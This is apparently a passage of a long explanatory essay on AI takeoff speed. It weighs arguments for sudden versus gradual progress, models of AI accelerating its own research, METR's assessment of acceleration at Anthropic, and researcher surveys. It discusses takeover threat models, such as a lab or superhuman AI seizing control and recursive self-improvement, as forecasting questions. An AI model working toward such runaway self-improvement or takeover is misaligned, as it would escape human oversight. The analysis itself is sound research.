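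Christiano also argues that if an early version of a method shows promise, investors will pay to improve it and competitors will copy it. He has pointed out that AI projects now cost billions of dollars, which makes the idea of nine people taking over the world with AI look even less plausible than it did in 2008. He thinks people are now really asking whether a company worth $10 trillion could grow explosively to $300 trillion.

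In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defended a much more abrupt version of the late discovery. He believes that large language models will never become superintelligent, but that a different method, closer to the way the brain learns, will. He argues that this method must be fairly simple, because the brain's design has to fit into the human genome and the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about a hundred million copies of much the same circuit. People with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. Nobody knows how the circuit works, so at least one very powerful learning method remains to be found.

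Byrnes guesses that the discovery is 5 to 25 years away. Once the new method does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence to take between zero and 30 further person-years of research. If the work divided evenly, a firm with 300 researchers could do 30 person-years in about five weeks. Forecasters who expect language models to reach superintelligence have estimated the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes also expects one gaming graphics card to be enough to train a human-level system, so tens of thousands of groups could do it.

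Byrnes expects so little warning because language models have raised the standard for new kinds of AI. They became useful quickly by imitating what people write. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, and nobody would choose it over a language model until it could speak and reason well. Byrnes thinks it would be almost finished by the time it could do something language models can't. Until then, it would look like another minor branch of AI research with a few enthusiasts.

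Critics in the discussion that followed doubted that the last stretch would be so short. One observed that language models also have a simple core, which a guide of about 30 pages could explain, yet developers took years to bring them to their present level. He expected people to combine early brain-like methods with language models, or to train them partly by imitation, and so to get useful products sooner. Byrnes replied that imitation would hinder such a system, because a language model learns to repeat a puzzling statement, whereas a person asks what it means.

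Another critic argued from evolution that the brain must consist of many separately useful improvements, because natural selection works by small changes that each have to be useful. But engineers may copy the parts in a different order. People developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that all worked, yet someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. So the evolutionary argument makes an all-or-nothing brain design less likely, but a project to copy the brain could still be all-or-nothing.

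The game of Go gives evidence for both sudden and gradual arrival. In one training run, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself, went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to above the best in about 25 hours. But successive Go programs took many years to get through the human range. One of Byrnes's critics estimates that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one at Go takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. How quickly developers could obtain that increase depends on how much computation the first human-level system uses. If it already fills the world's largest data centre, and the available computing power grows fourfold a year, a 300-fold increase takes about four years. If it runs on one gaming card, its owner can rent 300 cards the same day.

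The critic expects the first case. He thinks early versions of a new method would be perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain, so large companies would reach each level in their data centres well before anyone reached it on a home computer. Byrnes concedes that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. His exceptions include Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases, but nobody had spent billions of dollars looking for those. A better reply is his example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics that has long carried a million-dollar prize and the promise of lasting fame. Some problems stay unsolved for decades even when people badly want the answer, and the answer may still be short.

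Byrnes's scenario is coherent, and progress in language models does little to refute it, since he expects the danger to come from their successor. But it assumes that language models will reach a ceiling, which he stated as a belief without arguing for it, and that early versions of the successor will be almost worthless. The second assumption is more doubtful, because a robot that learned a new task in an afternoon would find buyers even if it couldn't hold a conversation.

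### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare people with chimpanzees in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page that accompanies their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two brains have the same main parts, and people have no special engineering module that explains why they can go to the moon. The main visible difference is that the human brain is three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew and improved in small steps over a few million years, yet the difference in what people and chimpanzees can do is enormous. A modest increase in size or a small change in design might similarly make AI far more capable.

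Yudkowsky had made two further points in the debate with Hanson. The first was that numbers can't make up for the difference between chimpanzees and people, since four chimpanzees have as much brain between them as one person but can't do what one person does. The second was that people are probably only just clever enough to build a technological civilisation. If a smaller change to a chimpanzee had been enough, a less intelligent species would have built one first. So intelligence far above ours may be possible, though evolution had no time to produce it.

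*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* suggests that one improvement in our ancestors' minds led to another. Apes that could model other minds became better at modelling their own, which helped with language, which led to politics, which rewarded those who could outwit their rivals. In the essay's phrase, our ancestors fell up the stairs. Each step made another large step available, so evolution didn't have to speed up.

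AI Impacts answers that evolution selected for short-term survival and reproduction, and that human skill at engineering and science was a by-product. Early humans weren't clearly further ahead of earlier hominids at surviving and reproducing than those hominids were ahead of other animals. If a breeder had spent millions of years selecting apes for engineering, chimpanzee-sized brains that were fairly good at it would probably have appeared long before human-sized ones. AI companies are more like the breeder than evolution, because they work directly on abilities that customers will pay for. Christiano gives the same answer.

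People also succeed by working in groups, and no one could reach the moon alone. Much of our advantage over apes may come from language, which lets people share discoveries. AI systems have had this advantage from the beginning, since they learn from what people have written. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that, for this reason, language and science may not be a threshold for AI as they were for our ancestors.

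Growth in size alone gives little reason to expect a leap. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Yudkowsky and Soares cite an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, which came four years later and would be 1,200 times larger. If the step from ape to human is counted as a 3.5-fold increase in brain size, language models took more than five such steps in those four years. They improved a great deal, but they didn't surpass their predecessors as completely as humans surpassed chimpanzees. The comparison is loose because parameters aren't the same as brain volume. AI Impacts also argues that if extra hardware brings outsized gains, developers will already be using large amounts of it by the time they get near human level, so no large unused gain will remain.

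The reply about selection is good but limited, because companies select for what they can measure, such as test scores, users' ratings and success at predicting text. An important ability that nobody is measuring could appear as a by-product, as engineering did in apes. So the human case is better evidence that AI may surprise its developers with particular new abilities than that its general usefulness will jump.

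### Smooth causes with abrupt effects

Yudkowsky and Soares's main comparison is with nuclear fission. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is below 1, an average chain that starts with one fission contains

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

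fissions in total, and then dies out. If *k* is above 1, the reaction keeps growing until something stops it.

| Multiplication factor *k* | Fissions in an average chain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.9994 | About 1,700 |
| 1.0006 | No limit |

Fermi's team built the first reactor in Chicago by stacking layers of graphite and uranium, each of which raised *k* a little. After adding the 57th layer, they slowly withdrew the last control rod, and *k* reached 1.0006. The intensity of the reaction then doubled every two minutes. In Yudkowsky's account, it ran for 28 minutes, which is 14 doublings, or about a 16,000-fold increase. The physics was the same at *k* = 0.9994 and *k* = 1.0006, but someone who had reasoned that 57 layers couldn't be very different from 56 would have put Chicago in danger.

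AI may have a critical value of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some measures of AI, such as the length of task it can complete, have risen along a fairly smooth curve, but they deny that this guarantees smooth effects. AI systems may be missing something like long-term memory or the ability to keep learning, and once developers supply it, the systems' other abilities may start to work together. Nobody knows which missing abilities matter, so nobody can tell how close AI is to the threshold.

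The comparison with a nuclear pile shows that a smooth rise can have an abrupt effect, so a smooth graph doesn't guarantee a gentle transition. It doesn't show that intelligence has a critical value. Fermi had calculated in advance that the pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 post remarked that the story therefore supports people with a well-tested model more than people who warn of surprises. Nobody can measure an equivalent of *k*, the neutron multiplication factor, for AI. Yudkowsky himself called the analogy inexact. Each neutron does the same thing as the last, but a programmer can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice.

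Fermi's team also had plenty of warning. Each time they pulled the rod out a little further, the radiation rose and then levelled off at a higher value, as expected from the table. If AI does have a critical value, there may be similar signs beforehand, such as improvements that lead to a growing number of further improvements before the process runs out. Observers could detect these signs only if they knew what to measure and laboratories let them measure it.

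A threshold can also lie in what people need. A slightly better boat may be the first that can reach the next island, and an AI slightly better than human workers may take jobs that a slightly worse one couldn't get. AI Impacts argues that such a threshold can make performance jump while value for money hardly changes, because manufacturers will spend more to reach it. If guns were a hundred times more useful when their bullets travelled at just over 500 metres per second instead of just under, and the best guns managed only 100, manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach 500. The first gun to do so would be much better but also much more expensive. Early nuclear weapons fit this pattern, with a huge jump in explosive power by weight but no obvious jump in the cost of a given amount of explosive energy.

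This answer works when manufacturers know where the threshold is and can reach it by spending more. It is much less reassuring about a threshold nobody knows about, and Yudkowsky and Soares claim that AI's thresholds are unknown. The answer is stronger for competition with human workers, because companies know exactly what they pay people and can see what an AI would have to do to replace them. There is also no single human level to pass, because workers differ in skill, jobs contain many tasks, and an AI usually becomes better than people at some tasks years before others.

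In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a sudden takeoff is decently likely, but that superhuman AI would kill everyone whether or not one happens. The possibility matters to them because a sudden takeoff would leave less time to respond. They compare waiting until AI is slightly better than people at everything to watching early hominids make fire and asking to be woken when they're halfway to the moon.

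### Cheap copies, first versions and uneven skills

Once a laboratory has one AGI, it can run many copies at little extra cost, so there might be millions within weeks. AI Impacts thinks that copying can make a jump larger but can't cause one. All software is easy to copy, and that doesn't normally make its usefulness jump. A programmer who writes a better audio player can put it on millions of computers, but those computers already have an audio player that is only slightly worse.

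If *n* computers each run a program that does an amount of work *q*, the total is *nq*. Replacing it with a program that does *p* on each computer changes the total by a factor of *p*/*q*, so the size of the jump depends only on how the new program compares with the old one, not on the number of computers. With a million computers and a program that is 5% better, the total rises by 5%. If the new program does ten times as much, the total rises tenfold, and because software is easy to copy, this can happen in days instead of decades. An AGI that appeared without any useful predecessors would spread fast and change a great deal, but its invention would already have been a jump.

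A more elaborate version of the argument starts from the fact that developers use far more computation to train a system than to run one copy of it, and they may use even more to search for the right design. If training takes three months and as much computation as one copy would use in 100,000 years, the same computers can run 400,000 copies when training ends. AI Impacts gives the same answer, because until then those computers could have been running hundreds of thousands of copies of the previous year's slightly worse system. It acknowledges that it may have missed a stronger form of this argument.

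New inventions sometimes score high on some measure from the start. The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build atom-wide ones first. AGI would be a very new kind of technology, so it might also start high on some ability that matters. AI Impacts replies that few people care about wingspan. If AGI started high on something important, some older and broader measure would jump too, and such jumps are rare. The atomic bomb is the closest thing to a counterexample, because the physics of chain reactions ruled out weak bombs. Nobody has found a similar reason to rule out weak AGIs, and people vary widely in ability even though all are generally intelligent.

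Uneven skills are a better reason to expect jumps, though small ones. An AI can't fully replace a worker until it is good enough at every part of the job, and by then it will be far better than the worker at some parts. Self-driving cars that are safe enough for every road might be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so cycling could suddenly become safer when those cars become common. People can often use a machine's strengths earlier, as drivers do when they let a computer navigate, which makes the gain more gradual. But a driver can't use a computer's reaction speed while still steering. AI Impacts points out that the same effect should appear whenever one process replaces another, and that large jumps are still rare.

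AlphaZero, a program that learned several board games by one method, may be an example of a jump in AI progress. AI Impacts had heard this claim but hadn't checked it, and wondered whether anyone had been trying to improve that versatility beforehand. The group would think jumps around AGI more likely, and take the popular expectation of them more seriously, if it found even one substantial jump in recent AI progress in an ability that people had already been working to improve.

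### A great distance and a single leap

Katja Grace had answered a simpler argument in 2009, after attending a conference about superintelligence. People told her that human-level AI would be so powerful that whoever built it would leap ahead of everyone else. She agreed that it would be powerful, but replied that this shows only that human-level AI is far above present technology, and people can cross a great distance in many steps. If somebody built such an AI tomorrow, it would certainly be a jump, and she took this as evidence that nobody would.

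In terms of Hanson's analogy, these people argued that the valley must be a helicopter ride away because it is so distant and so different from here. But a valley that far away could just as well be reached by a very long walk. Grace was equally unconvinced that intelligence has a single principle, which people would lack completely until they discovered it. Being able to imagine a simple, all-powerful principle for controlling the world isn't evidence that one exists.

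She then argued that to get ahead of everybody else, one group would need either one big jump or slightly faster growth for a very long time. Nobody sustains faster growth that long by luck, so it would require an innovation that no competitor could come close to matching. Humans did overtake other species this way, but species share almost none of what makes them successful, while human groups share a great deal.

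A group that kept its innovations secret would lose much of their value. Grace gives the example of writing. An inventor who kept writing secret would have had only his own notes to read, and people who shared a writing system would soon have had far more. Secrecy would thus have kept him from collecting all the world's knowledge and taking over, as someone who foresaw writing might have expected him to do. If nobody shared anything, each of us would know less than a cave dweller. Software especially improves because many people use it and find its faults.

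Suppose a laboratory makes 2% of the discoveries in its field, keeps them all secret and reads everything the others publish. It knows all of the discoveries, while everyone else knows 98% of them. After ten years, its lead is about ten weeks of the whole field's work. To get far ahead, it would have to make a large share of the discoveries itself or find one that mattered more than all the rest, and the second possibility depends on how lumpy progress is.

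Her argument is strongest against a small team that works alone, and weaker against a large company, which can sell access to its AI and learn from millions of users without revealing how the AI works. A company with a million capable AI workers could also have, inside its own data centres, the kind of community that Hanson thought Engelbart lacked. But it would first have to develop those workers, and unless it did so in one leap, its rivals would have workers nearly as good.

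### How many insights, and how useful the parts

Most of these disagreements depend on how many insights are still missing and how useful an AI is when it has only some of them. The number matters partly because progress is less predictable when it depends on only a few insights. Suppose each laboratory finds insights at random, and all insights are equally valuable. Over a period in which a laboratory can expect to find *n* insights, the actual number will typically differ from *n* by about √*n*. If AGI needs 400 more insights, the typical difference is 20, or 5%, so laboratories that work equally hard stay close together and forecasters can extrapolate. If it needs four, the typical difference is two, or 50%, so one laboratory may finish when another is only halfway, and nobody can predict the finishing date with much confidence.

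The usefulness of incomplete versions determines how much of this anyone outside the laboratories sees.

| Insights still missing | Incomplete versions | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|
| Many | Useful | Steady improvement in products, with several firms close together |
| Many | Nearly useless | A long wait with little to show, then a sudden arrival |
| Few | Useful | A few large improvements, each in use before the next |
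| Few | Nearly useless | Almost nothing, then AGI |

Hanson and Christiano expect something close to the first row, and Byrnes expects the last. The second row resembles the Atlantic crossing, where aeroplanes improved for sixteen years before any could make the trip, although those aeroplanes were useful for other things in the meantime. Yudkowsky's position in 2008 was nearer to the last two rows, and he and Soares now say that nobody knows how much is missing.

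Evidence about the usefulness of incomplete versions is easier to get than evidence about the number of missing insights. Language models of many levels of ability have found users, so if they lead to AGI, the incomplete versions on that route have some value. This supports Christiano's view, but it doesn't apply to a method nobody has discovered yet. Researchers can't count missing insights in advance, because they usually recognise one only after somebody has found it.

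## Models of AI speeding up AI research

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic version of the feedback argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that surpasses the cleverest people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion", meaning a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each improvement makes the next come sooner. Yudkowsky later popularised the name "recursive self-improvement" for this process.

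Machines that design better machines would not necessarily make progress accelerate, because each improvement could take longer than the last. Most feedback loops in technology fade this way. Engineers have used computers to design chips for decades, and better chips gave them better design tools. Yet the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling chip density took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving steadily because the industry kept hiring more researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed ever more research.

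Unlike better chips, better AI may be able to do the research itself, so research effort could grow without anyone hiring more people. That effort would have to grow fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

### The number that decides the pace

The efficiency of AI software, *A*, is how much ability developers get from a given amount of computation. Cunningham and colleagues note that better methods cut the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is about nine and a half doublings of *A*.

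Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research. That speeds up progress by a factor of 2^λ, where λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. But the easiest ideas have also gone, which slows progress by a factor of 2^β. The growth rate of *A* is then

*c* × *A*ᵏ, with *k* = λ − β,

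where *c* sets the starting pace. Each doubling takes 2^(−*k*) times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain, work out as follows.

| *k* | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take | The tenth takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half as long as the last | 1 year | 9 hours |
| 0.2 | 13% less time | 2.9 years | 7 weeks |
| 0 | The same time | 5 years | 6 months |
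| −0.2 | 15% more time | 10 years | 21 months |

If *k* stayed above zero forever, *A* would become infinite after a finite time, which is 3.9 years in the second row. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so *k* must eventually fall, and the important question is how many doublings happen first.

It is hard to tell from early data which row we are in. Progress accelerates at *k* = 0.2 and slows at *k* = −0.2, but the first three doublings take about 16 months in the first case and 21 months in the second, a difference that ordinary variation in research could hide.

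The curve is continuous in every row, so the model describes how fast AI improves and gives no reason to expect a discontinuity. Outsiders might still see a sudden jump. At *k* = 1, the last eight doublings all happen in the final three months. If a laboratory released one AI system at the start of those months and the next at the end, the public would see efficiency improve 256-fold between releases, although the laboratory had passed through every level in between.

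### Davidson's three-year takeoff

Tom Davidson published an early detailed model of this feedback in January 2023, when he worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His main result, according to Astral Codex Ten, was an estimate that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected superintelligence to follow within about a year.

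In Davidson's model, the length of a takeoff depends first on how much more computation the second system needs than the first, after allowing for better software. He put the gap at one to nine orders of magnitude, most likely about four. He expected computation, adjusted in the same way, to grow about tenfold a year for a while, so four orders of magnitude would take about four years without help from AI. That time shortens as impressive demonstrations attract more investment and AI takes over more of the research.

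An example that goes with the model shows why he expected AI to contribute so much. If 20,000 researchers double the efficiency of AI software in two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Suppose ideas are a hundred times harder to find by the time AGI exists. A doubling then takes 4 million researcher-years. The computers that trained the AGI could run about 100 million copies of it on a tenth of their capacity. If each copy works as well as a person, they would finish a doubling in 0.04 years, or about two weeks (rounded up to a month in the example).

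The model's dates now look wrong. Davidson guessed that investors would recognize AI's importance around 2034, which already looked late to his reviewer in 2023. But the dates and the length of takeoff depend on different inputs. The reviewer found that changing most inputs moved the dates without removing the acceleration. The acceleration disappeared if extra researchers contributed very little, if some tasks delayed all the others, or if he chose the model's "conservative" settings throughout. The three-year forecast is hard to check because people disagree about when AI became, or will become, able to do 20% of jobs.

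### Whether research pays back enough

Later work has concentrated on a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves enormously through better software, without additional chips. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that this could happen, because past research seems to have improved AI algorithms fast enough for feedback to overcome diminishing returns. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model its size as depending on how much automation initially speeds up research, on the returns to further research, and on how far software is from its physical limits.

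Researchers usually measure the return as *r* = λ/β, which is greater than 1 exactly when *k* is greater than 0. If progress has been steady, *r* is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort has tripled each year, since both staff and computing power at the leading companies have grown about that fast. They collect several estimates of how fast efficiency grows, which lead to very different values of *r*.

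| Efficiency multiplies each year by | What the estimate covers | Return *r* if effort triples |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Initial training, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 | Initial training, the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 | Initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5 | The whole process | 1.1 |
| 10 | The whole process | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the middle row for their own calculation, which puts AI software exactly on the boundary. The other rows fall on both sides of it, so the data don't show whether *k* is positive.

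Nobody outside the companies knows very well how fast research effort is growing, either. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort was growing tenfold a year, a threefold gain in efficiency would imply a return of only about 0.5. The older figures avoid this problem because AI did little of the research then. But they measure the return to human effort, and AI may be better or worse than people at finding the remaining improvements.

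### Experiments, chips and factories

The calculation so far assumes that more thinking produces more progress, but AI researchers also have to run experiments, and even a million brilliant ones would have to share the available computers. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research computing for final training runs and 90% for experiments and other trial training.

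Economists have a standard formula for how badly a scarce input holds up an abundant one. If thinking *T* and experiments *E* matter equally at the start, output is

(½*T*^ρ + ½*E*^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where a lower ρ means that one is a worse substitute for the other. Suppose that experiments stay fixed while AI multiplies the amount of thinking.

| Thinking replaces experiments | ρ | Output with 100 times the thinking | Output with unlimited thinking |
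|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 1 | 50 times | Unlimited |
| Moderately well | 0 | 10 times | Unlimited |
| Poorly | −0.5 | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| Not at all | −∞ | No change | No change |

Davidson's 2023 model used −0.5, which he thought fitted the most similar cases in economics. At that value, having a billion AI researchers instead of a hundred makes little difference, though he also expected AI to take over more of the tasks that hold up research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well research labour can replace computing in AI companies, using changes in the relative prices of the two. Their results were inconclusive, so nobody has measured the number on which much of the dispute depends.

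Eth and Davidson answer that the number of experiments needn't stay fixed. More efficient software reduces the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. They also argue that better methods can shorten training, in response to the objection that training a new system takes months. This reasoning works for experiments of a given size, but less well if researchers have to test every idea at the scale of the largest current model, because then the experiments grow along with the models.

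The value of a new training method may also depend on scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that many improvements in training methods help large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could limit progress with an extreme case in which a model's capability is the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*, where *T* now stands for training computation. With *A* = 50 and *T* = 100, capability is 5,000. Doubling *A* doubles capability to 10,000, but after that better algorithms add nothing without more computation. However, the pattern Gundlach and colleagues found may reflect what companies were looking for. They knew they would soon have more chips, so they looked for methods that suited large models. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for and find methods that don't depend on greater scale.

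AI might also speed up AI research only temporarily. Suppose that training consists of two kinds of computation that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress may be very fast for a while, but even if that half becomes free, the total cost only halves. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be most useful where it can easily check its results, as when it makes existing code run faster, and less useful for designing a new kind of model. They also think AI might improve faster and faster at narrow, checkable work such as mathematics and programming while improving slowly at messier work. This kind of acceleration would change AI research long before it changed farming or construction.

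Physical production limits the larger feedback loop, in which AI earns money that pays for more chips. This loop already exists at the level of a company. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* cites a stock-market filing showing that the AI company Anthropic earned 86 times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in the last quarter of 2024. But chip factories and power stations take years to build, and people can object to them. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* cited by Cunningham and colleagues. A software-only explosion would avoid these delays until AI needed more hardware or started to make physical goods.

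### Is the loop strong enough yet?

People still direct most AI research, so the simple model doesn't yet apply. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether feedback is already strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines an AI model's results on many benchmarks into a single score and is computed by the research group Epoch AI. In past data, doubling the computation behind a model adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. With *r* = 1, research effort must also double over those 4.5 points to keep progress from slowing, so each point must bring about 15% more research (nearer 17% if the gains compound).

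The actual figure comes from comparing two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. The calculation assumes that AI gave no speedup in February 2025. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them about four times as productive. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point brought about 9% more research, well below the threshold.

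The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If AI had made research 1.5 times as productive, each point would have brought less than 3%. But the threshold is as uncertain as the return to research. If the highest estimate in the earlier table is right and *r* is 2.1, the threshold drops to between 7% and 8%, so even 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average over a period when the effect was probably growing, so the latest models may add more. In a note on the paper, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems and employs two of the authors, calls the calculation "very loose" and says an extended, rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

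Some direct evidence suggests that AI's contributions to AI research run out quickly. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit and leaves the rest to people. METR tested this with a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, people had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and by the end each further 1% took about 16 hours of skilled work, or about $2,500. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an advanced entry. At that rate, $10,000 would have paid people to make about a 4% improvement, but the models made only small contributions. However, people had already found many of the easy improvements before the test, and the strongest models at AI companies are newer than those METR tried.

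### What AI companies report about themselves

AI companies have published many figures on how much AI helps them, but most don't measure the speed of progress. The blogger Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. The rise shows that researchers find the agents worth using, though a company that pays for the computers may let its staff use them for work of little value.

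Anthropic's filing gives larger numbers, reporting that its AI system, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September 2026, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. The second figure is less impressive than it seems. Suppose a programmer spends a share *q* of the week on work other than writing code, such as planning and reading results, and every piece of code still needs its usual amount of this other work. Even if writing code becomes instant, output can rise by at most a factor of 1/*q*. A 45-fold rise would need *q* to be about 2%, which is implausibly low. Much of the new code must therefore be work that nobody would have bothered with before, or that gets far less thought. Kwa, a METR researcher, applied similar reasoning to an eightfold rise that Anthropic reported earlier, though he says others at METR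 disagree with his assumptions.

People are now often the slowest part of the process. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that code review became the constraint once Claude was writing so much of the code. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* cites an Anthropic study which found that the company's agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person. If the agents needed less supervision, research could speed up considerably even if they became no smarter.

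Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes a measure of this independence, the R&D Automation Index. It grades research work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in this sense in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did none at AL5. Anthropic built the index from its own records, including internal messages. Even if the grades are accurate, an AI that led a quarter of the work could speed up the whole only slightly if that quarter was the easiest part.

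Anthropic's August risk report said that AI made research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company estimated a speedup of 1.5 times or more in the document that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and 1.7 times in the one for Claude Haiku 5.5.

Surveys of staff give much higher figures and deserve less trust. In a 2025 experiment, METR had experienced programmers do some tasks with AI and some without. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have become much better since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

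### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to interviews, computing data and results from unreleased models. Its main estimate is that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times.

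METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku document because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. If the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI.

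The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. The answers came from informal polls on the company's messaging system, and METR treated them as very weak evidence. Making individual staff 12 times as productive also wouldn't necessarily make the whole company 12 times as fast, since people who finish their analysis sooner may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

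These findings replace Anthropic's August estimate as the best guide to the current pace. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, which had also seen a private version of that month's risk report, said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". But outsiders can't properly check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the conclusions and defended the removals, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster.

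The index may also be too high. It covers tasks whose results are easy to check, where one would expect AI to help most. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison.

AI could double the pace of software progress once without starting a runaway acceleration. Suppose that AI assistance cuts the time it takes software efficiency to double from six months to three, but that *k* is −0.2 from then on. Each doubling then takes 15% longer than the last, so after five doublings, or about 20 months, the pace is back where it started. A company in this position and a company at the start of a runaway acceleration could report the same twofold speedup today. Telling them apart would require measuring whether the speedup keeps growing as the models improve.

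Anthropic's successive estimates of the speedup have risen, although partly because they count more models. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times and had little confidence in this conclusion. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, goes further and suggests that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that AI will soon do the parts of research it now does worst. METR found that Anthropic's researchers still mostly used AI as an assistant, though it saw signs that AI working alone would soon matter more.

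### What AI researchers expect

In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals, and asked roughly 300 of them how likely the feedback argument was to be "broadly correct". According to the argument, if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress would accelerate, including progress in AI itself, and this loop could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

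| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

53% thought the argument had about an even chance or better of being right, and the split was similar in the group's 2016 survey. The answers apply only if AI already does nearly all the research, and they concern technology in general, which faces physical delays that a software-only explosion would avoid. Someone who rejects the argument as stated might still expect AI software to improve ten times faster.

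The 2022 survey, with 738 respondents, asked about the period after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within thirty. Most of these researchers therefore expected a slower takeoff than Davidson did. But experts in building AI aren't necessarily experts in forecasting it, and they answered before AI was doing much of their work.

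In a smaller exercise that METR ran in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and forecasters with strong records 8%, that effective computation (hardware and software progress combined) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Fourteen months later, METR estimated an acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times at Anthropic. That estimate measures benchmark scores at one company, so it can't show whether the milestone will be met, but a threefold acceleration now looks more likely than the forecasters thought.

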